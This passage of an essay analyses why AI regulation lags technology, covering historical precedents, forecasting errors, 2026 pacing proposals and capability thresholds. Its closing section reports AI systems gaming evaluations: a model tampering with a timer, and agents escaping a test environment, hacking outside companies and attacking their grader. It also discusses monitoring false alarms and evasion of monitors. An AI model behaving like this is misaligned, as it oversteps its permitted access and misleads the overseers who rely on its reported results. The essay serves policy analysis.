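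Controlling nuclear weapons took longer still. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect only in 1970. Inspectors did not find a secret Iraqi programme until 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. Yet nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them in the 1970s. It helps that making bomb material still requires uranium or plutonium and large, specialised plants.

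| Technology | First alarm or use | Rules in force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (United States) | 1973 | 1975 | Under 2 years |
| Embryo research (Britain) | 1978 | 1991 | 13 years |
| CFCs (worldwide) | 1974 | 1989 | 15 years |
| Nuclear weapons (worldwide) | 1945 | 1970 | 25 years |

The quickest rules covered a technology that was changing month by month, and the slowest covered one that only a few governments possessed. Who had to agree, and what they stood to lose, seems to matter more than how fast the technology moved. But four famous cases can't establish a pattern, and the starting dates are debatable.

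*Social Control of Technological Risks* reaches a similar view from a wider range of cases, arguing that history refutes the extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, so regulators can predict the effects of a new engine's exhaust even if they don't understand the engine. Civil aviation has become very safe because operators build precaution into equipment and training. The hard cases include technologies that are difficult to define, such as AI. The term "AI" covers many different activities, so a rule may restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones.

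AI also lacks most of what made recombinant DNA easy to control. Private companies fund most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), so no public agency can set conditions through grants. These companies also already sell products, whereas Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, was founded a year after Asilomar.

### The record of AI laws

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models. Legislators added such duties during the negotiations. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became clear only after companies had deployed it widely, as one would expect from both Collingridge's argument and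 the pacing problem.

The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its first bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the Act was proposed. It can now evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

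Other duties take effect even later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU amended the Act in 2026 (*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, 2026). Some parts of the Act are easier to change. The Commission does not need a new law to revise the computing threshold used to identify the riskiest models, much as the parties to the ozone treaty can tighten its limits without ratifying them again.

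American states have moved faster. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours for such reports. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, though only from 2028.

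China was quicker than any of them. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. The regulator didn't need a vote in the legislature and could build on existing rules for online content. Companies must keep certain political content out of the generative AI services they offer to the public, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), companies must register exports of these technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

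The slowest talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that governments had not decided whether the text would be legally binding.

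### Why the rules come late

Only some of this delay comes from slow drafting. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposal into law because 27 governments and an elected parliament had to agree on a long text. China took four months, which shows that drafting can be much faster when fewer people have to agree. But rules made quickly can still be bad governance, for example if they help a government control what its citizens read.

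Some of the delay was deliberate. European legislators gave makers of general-purpose models two years before the Commission could fine them, and New York gave its developers about a year to prepare. Such periods can be sensible, since companies can't comply with a rule before they know what it requires. The high-risk duties were postponed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. But Chatham House, a British research institute, describes a broader retreat from regulation. The US government prefers to shield its AI industry, and the EU has shifted its attention from safety to competitiveness.

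Lobbying can look like deliberation from outside. Chatham House reports that France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker duties on the largest models because they feared for the competitiveness of European companies. It also reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. The companies clearly expected this spending to influence the rules, but the figures don't show how much it did.

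Regulators also often lack the computers and specialists to test a frontier model themselves, so they rely on what developers tell them. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Passing laws faster would not solve this problem. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper on robots, likewise separates the delay in noticing an effect from the delay in responding to it.

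If AI stopped improving tomorrow, drafters would finish their work and regulators would learn how the models behave, so those two delays would shrink. But companies would still lobby, and governments would still fear losing investment to their rivals. The talks on autonomous weapons suggest how strong these other causes can be. Faster drafting would have made little difference there, because the talks proceed by consensus and a few military powers can hold up everyone else. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

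Still, delays from other causes do more harm when technology moves fast. A year lost to lobbying over CFCs left regulators with the same chemicals to control, whereas a year lost over AI leaves them with more capable systems that have more users and a richer industry behind them. Chatham House doubts that governments will build a lasting system for AI before a crisis forces them to. Recombinant DNA offers some hope because scientists and officials restricted it before it had hurt anyone.

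### Underestimating exponential growth

Lawmakers may also start late because they misjudge how fast a technology is improving. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period, and people tend to underestimate it badly. Suppose a system's score rises from 100 to 200 in six months. Someone who expects it to gain another 100 points every six months will predict a score of 700 three years after the start, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 6,400.

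In 1975 the psychologist Willem Wagenaar and a colleague showed people series of numbers or graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to predict later values. Often, two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct one. Joris Lammers and colleagues found that people in the United States made a similar error in March 2020, when they thought coronavirus cases were rising in something closer to a straight line. Participants who learned about the mistake made it less often and supported social distancing more, so this bias can affect what the public will accept from a government.

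AI forecasters seem to have made the same mistake, at least in part. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July.

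Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd admits he had not fully appreciated that, on an exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

But forecasters can underestimate progress even when they understand exponential growth. Todd also attributes his early errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last. Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low.

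Whether this bias evolved is uncertain. To meet Li and colleagues' test for a mismatch, someone would have to show what straight-line guessing was for and that it once worked. Nobody has shown that natural selection produced it, though it could have served foragers well enough, since a herd or a store of food rarely kept doubling for long. Some evidence points to culture. In 2008 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked Mundurucu villagers in the Amazon, many of whom had little schooling, to place numbers along a line. The villagers left more space between small numbers than between large ones, as on a scale based on ratios, whereas American adults mostly spaced the numerals evenly. People who think in ratios should, if anything, find steady doubling easier to follow. But placing ten numbers on a line is very different from forecasting, so the study is only weak evidence that schools help to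 create the habit.

The evidence on training is mixed. In Wagenaar's experiments, neither special instructions nor everyday experience of growth improved people's predictions, but the coronavirus experiments were more encouraging. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that changing the presentation also helped. People underestimated an epidemic less when they read how often cases doubled instead of the daily growth rate, and the bias disappeared when they were asked how much time a policy would gain instead of how many cases it would prevent. An official can also avoid relying on intuition by putting the figures into a spreadsheet.

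Expertise in AI seems to help more than general forecasting skill, but Todd's comparison can't establish this. Experts may be more enthusiastic about their field, which looks like good judgement whenever progress is fast. They can also be very wrong. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to formally validate the result. Company leaders came closest overall, perhaps because they could see unreleased models, but they also had a commercial reason to predict rapid progress.

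Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Officials could learn from their errors the same way if they recorded their predictions and checked them every few months. They would also need up-to-date figures on what the best models can do, and the companies that build the models have most of those figures.

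## What this means for the design of AI governance

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies proposed limiting their own industry through waiting periods, shared capability limits and inspectors inside their offices. Each measure has a precedent in central banking, the ozone treaty or managed commons, but those precedents worked under conditions that frontier AI only partly meets.

### How AI compares with the three cases

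| | Village commons | Ozone treaty | Central banks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hold back | Neighbours | Fewer than two dozen CFC makers and their governments | A country's own ministers | A few leading companies and rival governments |
| What monitors measure | Cows, trees, water | Tonnes of chemicals | Inflation | Capability, which has no agreed unit |
| What the parties give up | Some grazing or water | Chemicals with affordable substitutes | A boost before an election | Progress in a technology with no substitute |
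| Military value | None | Little | None | High |

AI is easier to govern than the climate because it has few leading developers, and they depend on advanced chips that mostly come from one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that satellites can identify large data centres. But the important work happens in software, and satellite images can't show whether a company is training a harmless language model or a system with military uses.

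CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, and no safer product does the same job. AI is also useful in almost every industry, so far more people would lose something from a strict limit on AI than from the ban on CFCs.

Military rivalry may be the biggest difference. Governments that enjoy a rival's losses need more patience or faster detection to sustain an agreement, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants the other to have better weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

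### Seven devices and what they need

A company that has just trained a valuable model has a strong reason to decide that it is safe enough. The usual remedy for this problem, called time inconsistency, is to agree on the response in advance. For frontier AI, a law could name a capability threshold and say what a company must do on reaching it. This would also help officials who underestimate exponential growth, since they wouldn't have to notice the danger in time. But the law would need a measurement that companies and governments both trust, and there isn't one yet.

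An independent regulator with a narrow mandate would be harder for companies to lobby and for ministers to overrule. Its only task might be to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. But the public can judge a central bank by the inflation rate, and it would have no similar measure for this regulator. In the United States, the regulator might not stay independent, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably fire its head at will.

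Technical rules that experts can update without new legislation would ease the pacing problem. CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training an equally capable model takes about a third as much computing each year as it did the year before. A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore have to fall to about 10^25 within two years to cover the same abilities. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 to define a frontier model. Yet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that in a single training run. But unlike the engineers on the ozone treaty's panels, most experts on frontier models work for the companies that sell them, which would gain from lax limits.

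Better monitoring shortens the detection lag. In the earlier model, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation requires δ^k to be at least 0.5. Suppose two companies are perfectly patient, but each month there is some chance that one of them gains a permanent lead and has no further reason to cooperate. The table shows how long detection can take before cheating has a higher expected payoff than cooperating.

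| Monthly chance of a permanent lead | Longest workable detection lag |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13 months |
| 10% | 6 months |
| 20% | 3 months |
| 30% | 1 month |

Annual audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, are enough only for the first row of the table. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a faster method: outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic has agreed to this, but an evaluator who is there by invitation depends on the company's goodwill. Access also achieves little without the authority to get problems fixed. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, supervisors had found serious weaknesses but, by the Federal Reserve's own account, didn't act forcefully enough to get them fixed.

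Graduated penalties keep a minor lapse or a false alarm from destroying an agreement. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) works through such penalties in a prisoner's dilemma and treats Ostrom's principles as ways to align people and AI systems with an organisation's goals. For frontier AI, a late incident report might lead to a public warning, a repeated failure to a fine, and a secret training run to a ban on further training. But graduated penalties rely on first offences doing little harm, as when a farmer steals water once. A company's first serious breach might release an AI system that nobody can recall. Penalties for AI should therefore depend more on how dangerous the breach is than on the number of previous offences.

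Benefits reserved for members of an agreement give outsiders a reason to join. Countries that accept inspections could buy advanced chips from one another and sell one another AI services, much as members of the ozone treaty trade in restricted chemicals. This works only if outsiders need what the members have and can get it by joining. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. There are military reasons to keep the controls, but if they stay whatever China does, access to chips can't be a reward for cooperating.

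Overlapping authorities protect the public if one regulator makes a mistake or comes under the industry's influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should set a minimum, that states should mostly be free to go further, and that complying with the federal law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. An international body that could bind both American and Chinese developers is still missing.

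### A threshold that triggers a pause

A law might require any company whose model crosses a capability threshold to stop work on stronger models until it can monitor them reliably. The regulator would first need a way to measure capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports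 that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 over that period, so a small measurement error could hide a large change in what a model can do.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with basing a limit on it, including that it measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and doesn't capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards it for good answers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives scores on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149,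 so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first.

The second problem is that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce harmful behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so their figures aren't comparable. The regulator could solve that last problem by keeping its own secret test, but this wouldn't solve the other three.

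These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, which isn't quite what Pachocki proposed. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica likewise thinks, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), that monitoring and AI's share of the development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

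Suppose the regulator tests finished models on a scale like Anthropic's and sets the threshold at 200. If the test has a standard error of 3 points, a model whose true score is 203 has a 16% chance of scoring below 200. If the company can take the test three times and report only the lowest result, that chance rises to 40%. The regulator should therefore run the tests itself or count every attempt. To have at least a 95% chance of catching a model whose true score is 200, it would have to order a pause at measured scores of about 195 or higher. That would also stop some models whose true scores are below the threshold.

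The regulator must also test often. OpenAI's score rose by 22 points between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, or about two points a month. At that rate, a company could exceed the threshold by 12 points between tests six months apart. If AI doubled the pace of research, the company could exceed it by 24 points.

The law also has to specify which activities must stop. If it bans only the sale of the model, the company can still use the model internally to build a stronger one. If it bans only pretraining, the company can continue reinforcement learning. But a ban on all research would stop the safety work the company needs to do before it can restart.

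To end the pause, the company might have to show that its monitoring detects forbidden actions that evaluators planted. Even if the monitoring caught all 100 planted actions, it might still miss up to about 3% of such actions, and a much larger share of the kinds the evaluators hadn't thought of.

Enforcement might fail even if the measurements were good. Suppose obeying a three-month pause would cost the company $6 billion, and a secret breach has a 60% chance of discovery. A fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make cheating unprofitable. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, and New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The regulator would therefore need the power to stop the training, for example by ordering data centres to shut off the computing.

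A national regulator can't order companies in other countries to pause. If a company's closest rival is three months behind in another country, a three-month pause could erase its lead. The company would then lobby to weaken the law, and its government might agree.

### The proposals of 2026

None of the 2026 pacing proposals contains every part of such a system. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for the least. It called on the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 29 July 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including Amodei.

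The letter set no limit, which made it easy for employees of rival companies to sign. The ozone agreements also began without binding limits, which came two years later. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that without preparation, companies and governments may be unable to coordinate when they need to, or may have to use much worse methods. That is a good reason to build tools for coordination early, though with AI there may not be two years between a first agreement and binding limits.

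On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (*People must remain in control of the future*). Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Montreal Protocol contained targets, dates and trade restrictions from the start. The OpenAI proposal lacks equivalents, so it is closer to a statement of intent than to a commitment device.

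Amodei's November plan is more specific about checking. He wants a federal law with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company can't use its newest model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted only 14.

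Suppose the newest model lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the previous one. During a 90-day wait to use it, they do work that would have taken 60 days with it, so they lose 30 days. They lose 20 days in a 60-day wait and about five in a 14-day wait. If the newest model made them three times as fast, they would lose 60, 40 and about nine days. A waiting period therefore slows research more when AI contributes more to the research, as a speed limit on self-improvement should. But five days is a very small delay, and Amodei calls the 14-day period an experiment and says it may be lengthened.

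The difference between 14 days and 60 is some evidence for the incentive explanation. Amodei sees the danger and thinks a longer wait would be better, so short-sightedness can't easily explain why his company adopted a shorter one. The Straits Times points to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei considers this a substantial delay, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

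David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, draws the opposite conclusion from such voluntary steps. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports his argument that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's delay shows that they can act alone, as he says. OpenAI also says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But because of that disadvantage, such pauses will probably stay short unless competitors have to match them.

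Amodei also hopes reputation will spread good practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This resembles the social pressure in Ostrom's villages. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, and that it encourages others to race by staying in front to set an example.

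### Early rules can protect incumbents and mistakes

Sacks's second objection, reported by Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), is that Amodei's November plan is "regulatory capture", where a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Established companies can afford lawyers, evaluators and safety teams more easily than newcomers, so costly rules may protect them from competition. Critics who want regulation share some of this worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

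How far the charge is justified depends on the rule. An expensive licence for every developer would favour incumbents. A limit on the most capable models would help smaller companies, at least for a while, because the leaders would have to stop while the others caught up. But the leaders would benefit if the limit stopped newcomers from ever overtaking them. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of favouring incumbents by exempting small developers, as New York's revenue threshold does, and by keeping companies from choosing their own evaluators.

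Competition law is also a problem, because rival companies that agree to develop products more slowly may be acting as a cartel. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes a blunter view: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." A limit that legislators set in public would largely avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't need a private agreement.

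Rules can also make an early mistake permanent. CFG, which wants stronger governance, still fears that the EU AI Act was premature and could commit Europe to an approach that doesn't suit how AI develops. Kaplan's figures show how easily this could happen. If legislators had limited pretraining loss in the spring of 2024, the limit would not have covered the gain that o1 made through reinforcement learning later that year.

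One safeguard is to make each threshold expire after a year unless the regulator renews it. The regulator then has to review the evidence, and an outdated rule is less likely to last for decades, as the American ban on cancer-causing food additives has. But expiry also gives lobbyists a regular chance to block the renewal of a good rule. It may be better to let only the technical thresholds expire and make the duties to report incidents and admit inspectors permanent, since those will be useful whatever form AI takes.

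### Using AI to govern AI

If people are too slow or short-sighted to govern AI, perhaps AI should help them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. An AI system could read a new safety report in seconds, draft an amendment the same day and monitor training runs all night. It could also extrapolate an exponential trend without mistaking it for a linear one, and it would not have to win elections. CFG also suggests that AI could help detect threats.

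These advantages make AI most useful where institutions are too slow or short of staff. It would help less where the problem is incentives. A minister who ignores an expert's warning in order to protect investment can ignore the same warning from an AI. AI advice isn't necessarily far-sighted or impartial either, since a model can absorb human biases from its training text, and its developer decides which answers to reward.

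Regulators would probably have to get their best AI tools from the companies they regulate. A model might then underestimate the risks of its maker's products, whether by design or by accident. Using several copies of it wouldn't help much, because copies that share a blind spot would all miss the same danger. The jury theorem has a similar limit, since adding voters helps less when their errors are correlated. Regulators could use models from different companies, although models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

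AI systems can also cheat when measuring AI. CFG cites the evaluation group METR, which found that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with a timer to make its work look faster. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei writes that the agents also tried to hack the grader that was evaluating them. An AI inspector with a similar tendency might report whatever earned it a good rating.

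Another risk, CFG warns, is that governments could make an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, whereas human officials can refuse an order or leak it. A parliament that handed its decisions to such a system might govern faster, but its citizens would find it much harder to remove whoever controlled the system.

Regulators can limit these risks by using AI to raise alarms and having people decide how to respond. Reviewing the alarms still takes a lot of human work. Suppose a company's AI agents perform a million actions, of which 100 break the rules. A monitor that catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions will produce 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to check about 112 alarms to find each breach. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless actions, nearly half the alarms would be real breaches. But the monitor would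 still miss ten breaches, so inspectors would also need to check a random sample of the actions it hadn't flagged.
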